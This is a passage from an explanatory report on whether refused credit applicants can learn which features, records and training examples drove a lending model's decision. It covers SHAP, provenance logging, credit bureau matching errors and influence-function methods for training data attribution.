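The guarantee has practical limits. A lender that reports only one abductive explanation could name A and leave out B, which would be accurate but still hide the error. A program can find an explanation quickly for some kinds of model, but for others the search is computationally hard. A faster version checks only a sample of cases, so its guarantee covers only that sample.

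Létoffé and colleagues compared rankings from the corrected values with rankings from SHAP on ten tabular datasets and one of handwritten digits. They measured overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, focusing on the top five features. Average overlap ranged from less than 0.1 to 0.84 on the tabular datasets and was zero on the digits. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the datasets at the upper end. Low overlap also shows only that the two definitions lead to different rankings, not which ranking would help an applicant more.

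### An assessment against the AI Act

In April 2026, *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* ranked SHAP first of ten methods for the right to an explanation in Article 86, with a score of 0.80 out of 1. Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, scored 0.68, and RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to guide the choice of rules, scored 0.67. LIME got the lowest possible ratings for stability and resistance to manipulation.

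The researchers rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, starting with ChatGPT's estimates and revising them all. For Article 86, SHAP's overall score is the average of 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for simplicity. The faithfulness score is perfect because SHAP received a 5 for including no irrelevant features and a 5 for omitting no relevant ones. The paper restricts these ratings to exact values, but Létoffé and colleagues' examples show exact SHAP values failing in both ways.

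If both ratings were 3 instead of 5, SHAP's score would fall to about 0.67, and Anchors would overtake it. The researchers tested the ranking's stability by varying only the weight of each legal requirement, not their own ratings. They say the scores aren't proof of compliance.

### Models that people can read

The assessment left out models that are simple enough to read directly, since these don't need a separate explanation method. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) summarises her objections that after-the-fact explanations are unstable and often unfaithful, and that they provide no formal guarantee of accountability.

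The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate, and Krishna and colleagues note that complex models such as deep neural networks often do better than simple ones. Rudin replied that for tabular data with meaningful features, the difference is often small. Her view has some support in credit, where a team that included her entered FICO's public challenge with a readable model that added up points from several sub-scores, and reported that it was as accurate as neural networks. That is one dataset, and a small loss of accuracy could still cost a large lender a lot of money. But it is reasonable to expect a lender that claims it needs a black box to have measured the difference.

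Even with a readable model, the lender still has to choose which reasons to give for a refusal. The applicant's points table is as readable as a model can be, but the lender could still send her a notice that named the wrong feature or left out the phone bill. Because the table is readable, anyone who had it and her file could show that the notice was wrong.

Leonelli accepts much of Rudin's criticism but argues that her solution no longer works where organisations rely on large language models, because a decision tree can't replace a system that reads free text. Leonelli instead proposes using the language model to extract facts from the text and pass them to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by explicit probabilities, which then does the reasoning. People could inspect and challenge each step within the network. But they would still have to trust the language model's translation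 of text into variables, which Leonelli describes as the most uncertain part of the design.

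## Can a feature be traced back to the record behind it?

Even with a perfect feature attribution, the applicant with three records could learn only that "any adverse mark" lowered her score by 60 points. She can dispute a missed payment or a phone bill, but not a feature, so she needs to know which record set the feature to "yes". To find out, someone has to look at the program that computed it, because LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, as lenders normally use them, start from the finished feature values. Database researchers use the term *provenance* for a trace of which source records a computed value came from, and by what steps.

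### Where, why and how

*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) distinguishes three kinds of provenance. *Where-provenance* identifies the cell that a program copied a value from. *Why-provenance* identifies the rows that are enough to produce a result, and *how-provenance* describes how the program combined those rows.

The amount on the applicant's phone bill has where-provenance because the credit bureau copied it from a collection agency's data. The "yes" in "any adverse mark" has none because the program created that value rather than copying it.

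For a computed feature, why-provenance is more useful. Cheney and colleagues illustrate it with a travel website that lists agencies offering boat tours. BayTours is on the list because it has a row in the agencies table and two boat tours in the tours table. An older kind of trace, *lineage*, gives all three rows as one set, which doesn't show that either tour would have been enough. Why-provenance gives two sets, called *witnesses*, each with the agency's row and one of the tours.

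The applicant's adverse marks have the same structure. The lineage of the "yes" is {A, B}, while its why-provenance has two witnesses, {A} and {B}, because either record is enough to produce the "yes". The value alone doesn't show which records produced it, or how many. Changing it to "no" requires removing at least one record from every witness, which here means removing both A and B. The logic-based explanations gave the same answer, but this one depends only on the program that builds the feature, so a lender could work it out even if its scoring model were a black box.

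Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, write how-provenance as a polynomial. A plus sign joins alternatives, and multiplication joins rows that the program needs together. The polynomial for the applicant's feature is $a + b$. Anyone who has it can test a deletion without running the program again, by putting 1 for a record that stays and 0 for one that goes:

$$1 + 1 = 2, \qquad 1 + 0 = 1, \qquad 0 + 0 = 0.$$

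The adverse mark disappears only when the total reaches zero. Green and colleagues show why a list of contributing rows isn't enough to determine when that happens. Two results in their example both draw on rows $r$ and $s$, but one has the polynomial $2r^2 + rs$ and the other $2s^2 + rs$. If $r$ is false, the first becomes zero, while the second still has its $2s^2$ term.

The polynomials cover queries that select, combine and merge rows. They don't allow subtraction, so they are poorly suited to features that depend on something being absent, such as "no missed payments this year". Lineage covers more kinds of query but is less precise. For a maximum, it includes every row in the group, so the lineage of an applicant's worst delinquency would include all the milder ones.

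Why-provenance also can't show whether the lender's program read B or stopped at the first adverse mark without opening it. Two queries that always return the same results have the same minimal witnesses, however the computer runs them, so finding out what the program read requires a log.

### What to log, and who has it

Cheney and colleagues describe two ways to obtain provenance. In the *lazy* approach, someone works it out on request from the source data, the output and the program. This takes no work in advance, but it fails if the source data are gone. In the *eager* approach, the system saves the trace as it runs, which takes time and storage. *Where-Provenance*, a manual page for the current database tool ProvSQL, warns that this kind of tracking slows every query and advises users to turn it on only when they need it. A lender can't easily follow that advice, because it doesn't know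 which refusals people will challenge.

The lazy approach is risky for credit files, which change constantly. Suppose the lender refuses the applicant in March and the bureau deletes the phone bill in May. In June, a lazy trace would return only the missed payment, and the lender would wrongly conclude that the refusal was based on one genuine record.

An eager log for the phone bill might contain these entries:

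| What to log | Entry for record B | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A collection agency acting for a phone company | Credit bureau |
| Time of retrieval | 3 March, 10:14 | Lender and bureau |
| Matching rule | Same name, seven of nine Social Security digits | Credit bureau |
| Transformation | "Yes" if the file has at least one adverse mark | Whoever computes the features |
| Model version and threshold | Version 4.2; 650 points | Score developer; lender |

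The matching rule matters most here. With that entry, the bill looks doubtful at once. Without it, the bill looks like any other debt.

The practical difficulty, shown in the last column, is that the lender has to explain the refusal but the bureau holds the entry that would expose the mistake. Jankov and Piernot's November 2026 article *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* describes the same gap across AI supply chains. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, configuration, thresholds or retrieved documents. Suppliers also update their models, so without version records it may be impossible to establish which configuration produced a contested result. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) propose a "decision–action lineage" that runs from the source data to the decision and its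 effects, with minimum fields at each stage. They present the term as their own working vocabulary, not an established standard.

The AI Act would give the applicant limited help. As adopted in 2024, Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and Article 26 requires organisations using them to keep the logs they control, generally for at least six months. For credit scoring, these duties now start in December 2027. But Article 12 mostly sets out what the logs are for, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system. It specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the reference database and the input that led to a match. The applicant would need a very similar record for her phone bill, but the Act doesn't require one for credit scoring. The bureau also matches records to people before the scoring system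 receives any data, so the system's log may begin too late to include the error.

### Where the trace breaks

According to the FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012), about 30,000 organisations supplied data to the three national credit bureaus, which sorted it into files on roughly 200 million people. Social Security numbers were often missing or mistyped, so the bureaus accepted a record whose number didn't match if the other details matched well enough. Unless the bureau saves its reasons for a match, no one can later tell a stranger's bill in the file from the person's own debts.

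*TransUnion v. Ramirez* shows how little some companies have required for a match. The US Treasury keeps a national security list of people businesses may not deal with, and TransUnion sold a service that checked consumers against it. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion, included in an appendix that TransUnion (2020) filed with the Supreme Court, the software compared only first and last names. TransUnion could have run more accurate searches, and another appeals court had warned it in 2010 that the practice broke the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

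In 2011 a Nissan dealership in California told Sergio Ramirez that he couldn't buy a car on credit because he was on the "terrorist list". His name was similar but not identical to one on the list, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled as terrorists* (2021). TransUnion had flagged anyone whose name was a "potential match", according to Justice Brett Kavanaugh, whom Law & Crime quotes. The dealership treated the potential match as a confirmed one. The mistake was in the link between the Treasury's list and Ramirez's file, so checking the list for errors wouldn't have helped him. A log entry reading "matched on first and last name only" would have revealed the mistake.

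Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. The jury found that TransUnion had broken its duty to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy (CFPB, *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*) and awarded $60 million, which the Ninth Circuit reduced to $40 million. In June 2021 the Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to four, holding that only people who had suffered concrete harm could seek damages in federal court (SCOTUSblog, *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*). On the accuracy claim, only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses qualified. The other 6,332 had alerts from the same crude rule, but TransUnion had never sent those alerts out. Our applicant is in a better position than those 6,332 because her lender did receive the phone bill.

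A trace can also fail after the match. Data brokers buy and resell personal data, and the original source can be lost at any sale. Article 15(1)(g) of the GDPR entitles people to "any available information" about where an organisation got data that it didn't collect from them, but a broker that never recorded the source can't supply it. Databases also overwrite old values. A field for the current card balance may hold only this month's figure, although the lender relied on last month's. Corrections can destroy evidence too. When a bureau removed an item during the FTC's study, the researchers couldn't tell whether an investigation had shown it to be wrong or the supplier had failed to verify it.

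A scoring model can use an *embedding* in place of named features. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text or a whole account history. Each number may depend on every record that went in, in which case its lineage is the entire file. That lineage is accurate, but it doesn't help anyone find one bad record.

### How often the records are wrong

The FTC's study is old, but its design is still unusually good because it didn't rely on people's own opinions of their files. A helper went through 2,968 credit reports with 1,001 participants. When a participant found a likely error that could affect a score, FICO calculated what the score would be if she were right. She then disputed the item through the ordinary legal process. After the dispute, FICO rescored the original report with only the bureau's changes, so that new activity on her accounts couldn't affect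 the comparison.

Of the participants, 262 (26%) disputed at least one such item. Scores then changed for 129 of them, and for most of those 129 the largest change was under 20 points. According to the FTC's summary, about one participant in 250 had a change of more than 100 points.

These figures could be too high or too low. Only 3.9% of the people invited took part, though they resembled the others in most relevant respects. Participants mainly disputed errors that hurt them, so the study provides little evidence about errors in people's favour. The researchers counted an error as confirmed only if the bureau changed the report. If every allegation had been correct, 11.6% of the reports would have gained a higher score, compared with the 6.6% that did. The more recent surveys NCLC cites give no sign that the problem has gone away.

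A refused applicant can use her adverse action notice to start a dispute. According to FTC testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, the notice must tell her that she can get a free report from the bureau that supplied the lender's report and dispute what is in it. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the bureau generally has 30 days to investigate, or up to 45 if she sends more information. It must pass her evidence to the supplier of the record, and correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or can't verify. It can restore a deleted item only if the supplier certifies that it is accurate, and it must then tell her. If the bureau leaves the record unchanged, she can add a statement to her file.

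This procedure works better when the balance is wrong than when the debt belongs to someone else. The collection agency can check its records, find that someone with the applicant's name owes the money, and truthfully confirm the debt. The mistake may have been the bureau's decision to put the debt in her file. If she knew how the bureau matches debts to files, she could ask it to compare the address and date of birth. Correcting the file might not get her the loan.

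Participants in the FTC's study disputed 502 debts in the collections category and said 413 of them weren't theirs. The bureaus changed 209 of the 413, or about half. When participants disputed an item with all three bureaus, the bureaus acted differently 30.5% of the time. Some of those differences must come from how the bureaus investigate, because the debt was the same.

### Tracing the training data

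How many points an adverse mark takes off a score depends on training examples, which also have sources. *Traceprop* (Nautival, September 2026) presents a tool that tries to link training data attribution to data lineage. During training, the computer calculates how each example would change the model's settings, then normally discards the result. Traceprop saves a compressed version, along with the source file and row numbers. An auditor could later use influence scores, which the next section explains, to estimate which rows influenced an output, then look up where those rows came from.

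Saving this information adds fairly little to training time. For a language model with a billion parameters, it added 2.6%, compared with 10.7% for the fastest version of a rival tool, LogIX. For a model nearly seven times larger, the figures were 11.3% and 27.0%.

The evidence that the scores are right is weaker. Nautival retrained a small model on random subsets of its training data and checked how well the scores predicted the results. The correlation was about the same for Traceprop (0.641) and LogIX (0.639). On a larger, pretrained model, it fell to about 0.07, and the methods were statistically indistinguishable. At finding mislabelled examples, attribution did no better than a simpler measure that needed no attribution.

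Another test, closer to lending, measured how well Traceprop could identify which source table mattered most for a prediction. On two loan datasets, its precision was 0.567 and 0.670, compared with 0.524 and 0.619 for a baseline that didn't use the training examples. The gains are small, and they require a known link between each feature and its source table, which many lenders lack.

Nautival also offers an export format for the AI Act's logging duty under Article 26. That duty concerns the logs a system generates in use, so a record of its training data would be at most part of what a lender needs. The sample export lists files, row numbers and processing steps, but not when anyone retrieved the data or how they matched a row to a person. If a bureau had already put one person's bill in another person's row, an auditor could use Traceprop to trace back to that row but not beyond it.

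## Can influence functions show which training records shaped a decision?

If a learning algorithm set the applicant's 60-point deduction for adverse marks, she could ask which past cases made it 60 rather than 20. This is a separate question from which of her own records counted against her. Training data attribution tries to identify those past cases by estimating how the model's output for her would change if particular examples had been left out of training.

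The best-known method is the *influence function*, a formula that estimates the effect of removing a training example without retraining the model. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s and 1980s to find data points that distorted a regression, often in tiny datasets. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

### Deriving the formula

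A model's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts, such as the deduction for an adverse mark. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters and $L(z,\theta)$ for the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts training example $z$. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $R(\theta)$ over all $n$ examples. The derivation has four steps:

1. Give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. Training would then minimise $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$ and arrive at slightly different parameters, $\hat\theta_\epsilon$.

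2. At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

3. Differentiate this equation with respect to $\epsilon$ and then set $\epsilon = 0$. If $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$ at $\hat\theta$, the result is

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

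4. Each example has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. By the chain rule, the model's output $f$ for the applicant changes by approximately

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The right-hand gradient, $\nabla L$, measures how strongly the training example pushes the parameters to change. It is close to zero for a case the model already predicts well and large for one it predicts badly. The inverse Hessian accounts for how tightly the other examples constrain the parameters. If changing the parameters in some direction would barely increase the loss on those examples, a single example can move the parameters a long way in that direction. The left-hand gradient, $\nabla f$, measures how sensitive the model's output for the applicant is to the parameters. A past case therefore affects her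 score only if it moved parameters that the score depends on.

Koh and Liang mostly apply the last step to the loss on a new case instead of the output. A positive influence then means that extra weight on the training example makes the new prediction worse, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. But calculating a loss requires the correct answer, and nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the output is more useful in her case.

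The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and strictly convex, so that it has only one minimum, and that training reached that minimum. Logistic regression, a standard method for fitting scorecards, can meet these conditions, but neural networks usually don't. The formula doesn't apply to models made of decision trees either, because a small change in an example's weight can abruptly change where a tree branches.

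Calculating the Hessian also takes a lot of computation, because a model with $p$ parameters has $p^2$ second derivatives. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, and even its Hessian has about 61 million entries. They avoid building the matrix by approximating $H^{-1}\nabla f$ once for each decision, using only products of the Hessian with a vector. They then multiply the result by the gradient of each training example.

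### A model trained on 1,000 applicants

Suppose a model learns from 1,000 past applicants, 200 of whom defaulted, and predicts the same risk, $\theta$, for everyone. With a squared loss, $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment, the value of $\theta$ that minimizes the total loss is the average of $y$, 20%.

The gradient for a defaulter is $0.2 - 1 = -0.8$, and the Hessian is 1. The output is $\theta$ itself, so its gradient is also 1. According to the formula, removing one defaulter changes the prediction by $-0.8/1{,}000$, or −0.08 percentage points. Retraining gives $199/999$, which is almost the same. The table compares the formula with retraining for this and some other removals:

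| Past applicants removed | Prediction after retraining | Prediction from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| One who defaulted | 19.92% | 19.92% |
| One who repaid | 20.02% | 20.02% |
| 13 who defaulted | 18.95% | 18.96% |
| All 200 who defaulted | 0% | 4% |

A defaulter has four times the influence of someone who repaid, because default is the rarer outcome and the model predicts it less accurately. The formula becomes inaccurate in the last row because it extrapolates linearly from the effect of a tiny change.

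Now suppose that the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 19%. No single past case decides a refusal, since bringing the prediction below the threshold would mean removing at least 13 of the 200 defaulters, and any 13 would do. On Halpern's measure, each defaulter has a degree of responsibility of 1/13, so a list of the "most influential" ones would be arbitrary because they are all tied. Real models distinguish between applicants, so the ties are not exact, but with many similar past cases, one training example will rarely decide the outcome.

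### When one past case matters

The exception is an applicant who resembles very few people in the training data. Suppose a lender estimates a separate risk for a group with only four past members, three of whom defaulted. The estimate is 75%, and it would be 100% without the one member who repaid. The formula gives 93.75% instead of 100%, so it is also less accurate for small groups, where a single example matters most.

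Koh and Liang tested influence functions on a logistic regression that predicted which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The training data covered about 20,000 patients, including 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. The researchers deliberately deleted 20 of the children who hadn't, which left three returns among four children, and the model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one of these children, chosen at random, the four children left in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

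Looking at the features had not revealed the problem. The model had 127 features, and 14 of them had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. An analyst could have seen that age contributed to a prediction without finding out that the model had learned about children from four cases.

Large neural networks can also memorise individual cases. In 2020, Feldman and Zhang measured how much more often image classifiers labelled an image correctly when it was in their training set than when it was left out. They found that classifiers memorised some unusual images, and that this improved their predictions for the few similar images in the test set. Similarly, an applicant with a rare combination of circumstances could receive a score that depends heavily on one other person's loan.

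Koh and Liang also showed that someone can create such dependence deliberately. For each test image that a dog-and-fish classifier had labeled correctly, they looked for a change to one of the 1,800 training images that was too small for a person to see but would reverse the prediction after retraining. They succeeded for 335 of the 591 test images.

### Other methods

The direct approach is *leave-one-out retraining*, which deletes one training example, retrains the model and compares the outputs. Scoring every example this way requires one training run per example. Like deleting the applicant's records one at a time, it can also miss the effect of two nearly identical past cases, because deleting one leaves the other in place.

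*Data Shapley*, which Ghorbani and Zou proposed in 2019, treats training examples as the players in Shapley's formula and the model's performance as the winnings. Near-duplicates share the credit. The same calculation can be applied to a single prediction, but it averages over many training sets that no lender would use. In the model above, the second applicant added could move the predicted risk by 50 percentage points, while the thousandth moves it by less than 0.1. Calculating the values exactly requires training on every possible subset, so researchers estimate them from a sample of subsets.

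*Datamodels* replaces this average with a regression. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and record each model's output for the applicant. They then fit a linear model that predicts the output from which examples were in the subset. Each example's coefficient is its score. This resembles LIME, with training examples in place of features.

*TracIn* follows training as it happened. When an algorithm updates the parameters on example $z$, the loss on another case $x$ falls by roughly the product of their two gradients. TracIn adds up these products over saved versions of the model:

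$$\sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla L(x,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

Here $\theta_t$ are the parameters at checkpoint $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the size of the update. The method needs no Hessian, but it requires saved checkpoints.

*TRAK* also starts from gradients. It compresses each example's gradient with a random projection, which makes the Hessian small enough to invert. It then approximates the network with a model that is linear in the compressed gradients, applies an influence formula to that model, and averages the results over several trained networks.

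Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExPLAIND* that TracIn's total has no exact connection to the model's prediction, and they derive a sum that does. It adds together the untrained model's output, a contribution from every training example at every step, and a term for weight decay, a common technique that keeps parameters small. On three small networks, the sum reproduced all the classification decisions. But it describes only the training run that took place. It doesn't show the effect of removing an example, because the later steps would then have been different too.

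### Testing the estimates

Researchers now usually test these methods with the *linear datamodeling score*. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training data, each missing the same fraction of examples.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output for a test case.
3. Use the attribution method to predict the same outputs without retraining.
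4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and true outputs.

A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets perfectly, and 0 means it did no better than chance. The correlations for Traceprop in the previous section are scores of this kind. Nautival also tested how much the Hessian term helps. Products of gradients alone scored between 0.59 and 0.60, and adding an approximation of the Hessian raised the score to 0.64.

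The score uses ranks, so a method can do well even if its estimates are ten times too large. But a refused applicant needs to know whether the effect would have been large enough to take her across the threshold. Ilyas and Engstrom compared individual predictions and found that those from TRAK and from EK-FAC, an influence function method with a compressed Hessian, were of the wrong order of magnitude.

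### Early results and doubts

Koh and Liang's own tests were encouraging. For the digit model, the formula's predictions closely matched the results of leave-one-out retraining for the 500 most influential examples. They also tested a small neural network that violated the formula's assumptions. It had 2,616 parameters and had not finished training, yet the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

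In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tried to extend that result to larger networks and mostly failed. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation for the test image with the highest loss fell from 0.87 for a small network like Koh and Liang's to 0.22 for ResNet-50, a standard network with 50 layers. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training images, the correlation was below 0.15 for both test images they used.

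Their smaller experiments help explain the decline. With a tiny network, they could calculate the Hessian exactly, which removed one source of error. The correlation was 0.97 when they trained the network with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. For one network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. A lender could therefore find that the method works well on average and still give a particular applicant a bad answer.

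The retraining used for comparison was unreliable on ImageNet. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for slightly longer without removing any images, the loss on one of the two test images changed considerably. Removing one image out of 1.2 million may have too small an effect to detect. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, still described the reason for the fragility as unclear, and examined how researchers validate the method.

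### What the formula estimates in a neural network

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offered the most useful explanation. They traced the mismatch with retraining to five sources:

- The formula describes small adjustments to the existing model, but leave-one-out retraining starts again from the beginning and may end at a different minimum.
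- To make the Hessian invertible, researchers add a damping term, which in effect penalises large changes to the parameters.
- Developers often stop training early. Retraining then also includes the effect of further progress on the other examples.
- The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
- The program only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

The last two are calculation errors, and they were small in most of the experiments. The first three were larger, and they arise because the formula estimates a different effect, that of adjusting the existing model to do worse on one example while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were. Bae and colleagues call this adjusted model the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

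They deleted 20 training images, one at a time, from networks that recognise handwritten digits. The table gives the rank correlation between the influence estimates and three ways of measuring the true effect on test loss:

| Network | Retraining from the start | Further training from the existing model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
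| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions per network, the individual figures are rough. The images were also chosen at random, and most random images have little effect. Koh and Liang had tested only the most influential images, and had continued training the existing network instead of retraining from scratch. Both choices made a good match more likely. Even so, the difference between the first and last columns is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

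Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions aren't necessarily fragile. That is fair for a developer looking for suspicious examples, because an example that strongly affects the existing model deserves a check whatever retraining would do. The conclusion is less helpful to a loan applicant. If a lender with a neural network told her that it would have accepted her but for certain past defaults in its training data, she would take this to mean that a model trained without them would have accepted her, and influence functions give little evidence of that. Bae and colleagues found that all five discrepancies were small for regularised logistic regression, so a lender with that kind of scorecard could make the claim with more confidence.

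### Randomness in training

Retraining a neural network on the same data can give a different model, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are usually random. One version might accept an applicant near the threshold and another might refuse them, and that difference can't be attributed to any past case.

*f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) found that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK gave inconsistent scores when the order of the training data changed. One experiment changed only where two images of the digit 1 appeared in that order. The same image received a high score when the network was trained on it early and a much lower score when the network was trained on it later.

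Averaging an example's influence over many training runs produces a stable number but hides whether the effect is consistent or occasional. Panda and colleagues compare one example whose removal always changes accuracy by 0.1% with another whose removal changes it by 1%, but only one time in ten. The average effect is the same, but someone who plans to retrain once should care more about the first example, and someone who will train many models and keep the best should care more about the second. Panda and colleagues instead define influence by how easily a statistical test could tell models trained with the example from models trained without it, and estimate this from a single training run.

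In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) likewise compare whole ranges of possible models. In a small regression, removing one training point changed the average prediction most, while removing a different point changed the range of predictions most. Removing that second point made the predictions much more uncertain but moved the average only modestly. In lending, a past case of that kind could determine how much an applicant's result depends on luck, even if it hardly affected her expected score. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also show that influence functions emerge from their framework as a limit of long training, without assuming a single minimum, which may help explain why influence functions sometimes work for neural networks.

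Ilyas and Engstrom remove the randomness from training by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, so the same training set always produces the same model. They then ask how that specific model would have differed with different training data. This is the right question for an applicant who was refused, because a specific model made the decision.

MAGIC calculates the influence function exactly for a fixed training run. It starts from the finished model's output for one test case and works backwards through every training step. At each step, it reloads the model's state and calculates how much the weight of each example in that batch contributed to the final output. An example's influence is the sum of its contributions. Unlike the inverse-Hessian formula, this method doesn't require training to have reached a minimum.

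Ilyas and Engstrom trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and removed random sets of 1% of the examples. MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.96, far above the 0.25 of existing methods, and its predicted losses were about the right size. The scores fell as they removed more of the data, up to 20%, because MAGIC still extrapolates in a straight line from the effect of a small change, as the formula did when all 200 defaulters were removed.

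MAGIC's main drawback is that explaining one prediction takes three to five times as long as training the model, which was about 15 minutes on one processor for the CIFAR-10 network. For a single prediction, that is much faster than TRAK or EK-FAC, but those two methods can reuse most of their work for later predictions, while MAGIC must repeat its calculation each time. To explain 10,000 refusals, a lender would need the equivalent of 30,000 to 50,000 training runs. It could use MAGIC only for people who complain, if it had kept the training data, the starting parameters and the order of the examples.

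MAGIC also requires the result of training to change smoothly when the weights given to training examples change slightly, and many standard training procedures don't meet this condition. Developers can often find a smooth variant, but a lender would have to adopt it before training the model that makes the decisions. If the lender trained a smooth substitute afterwards, the explanation would again be of a different model from the one in use.

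### Lending decisions that change later data

All these methods treat the training set as fixed, except for the examples someone removes. In lending, the model's decisions affect its later training data, because a lender observes repayment only from people it accepts. If an early default makes the model stricter towards self-employed applicants, the lender will refuse more of them and never find out whether they would have repaid. Removing that default from today's training set doesn't add the repayment records that the refused loans would have produced.

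*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that attribution in such settings should also measure a record's effect on future data. This applies to a lender that retrains its model every few months on data from its own customers. The lender's influence scores could be accurate for the latest round of training but still understate how much an early case affected the decision about the applicant.

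### Measuring information instead of blame

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, propose a different quantity. They score a set of training examples $S$ by how much more uncertain the prediction for a person would be without it:

$$\text{information loss} = \mathcal{H}(f_* \mid D \setminus S) - \mathcal{H}(f_* \mid D).$$

Here $D$ is the training set, $f_*$ is the prediction and $\mathcal{H}$ is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. An ordinary network gives a single answer without an uncertainty estimate, so the method uses the network's gradients to build a Gaussian process that approximates it. A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose predictions include uncertainty.

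For a simple average of $n$ cases, the information loss from removing one is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{n}{n-1}$. That is 0.0005 for a past applicant among 1,000 and 0.14 for one among four, so rare cases stand out clearly. The measure also handles groups better than most influence methods, which add up the scores of individual examples and so count near-duplicates several times over. Tailor and colleagues score the group as a whole.

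A refused applicant could use this measure to learn which past cases the model relied on most to assess someone like her, but not which of them counted against her. Given the trained network, a past case's score has no plus or minus sign and doesn't depend on whether that borrower defaulted or repaid. The method seems better suited to showing that a prediction had little evidence behind it. If four past borrowers supply most of the information about her, she has a good reason to ask for a human to review her file.

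### What a refused applicant would gain

Even a perfect influence score would not help the applicant correct her own file. None of the training examples is hers unless she was once a customer whose loan entered the training set. The laws described earlier mostly cover her own data and the factors considered in her case, so they don't clearly entitle her to a list of the training examples.

The training records are other people's private data. A lender that showed an applicant the ten most influential records would disclose strangers' debts, incomes and defaults. Removing names may not be enough, because a combination of age, occupation, town and loan amount can identify someone. The privacy risk is greatest when influence scores are most informative. If only four people shaped the applicant's score, their records would tell her more about it, but those people would be easy to recognise. When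 hundreds of similar borrowers shaped the score, a summary of the group would reveal little about any of them but would also tell her little. A regulator could examine the records in confidence, but the applicant would have to trust its findings.

Technical privacy protections can rule out this method. *Differentially private* training limits how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise to hide the remaining effect. Panda and colleagues use the same mathematics to define influence. They count an example as influential if one can tell from the model whether it was in the training data, which is what differential privacy is designed to prevent. A lender that uses strong privacy protection therefore can't point to a decisive past case, but it can assure the applicant that no other person's loan mattered much on its own.

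*Federated learning* creates a different obstacle. Several organisations train a shared model by sending updates to a central server without sharing their data. Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2025) argue in *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* that this blocks training data attribution, because nobody can inspect the whole training set. They are writing about hospitals, but the same would apply to a group of banks. Their conclusion is a little too strong, because each bank could still calculate gradients for its own past customers, and the paper itself describes attacks that extract information about training data from federated models. But no one could readily compare the influence of all the past cases, and an outsider would find it even harder to check the result. Feature attribution would remain possible.

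### Finding bad training data

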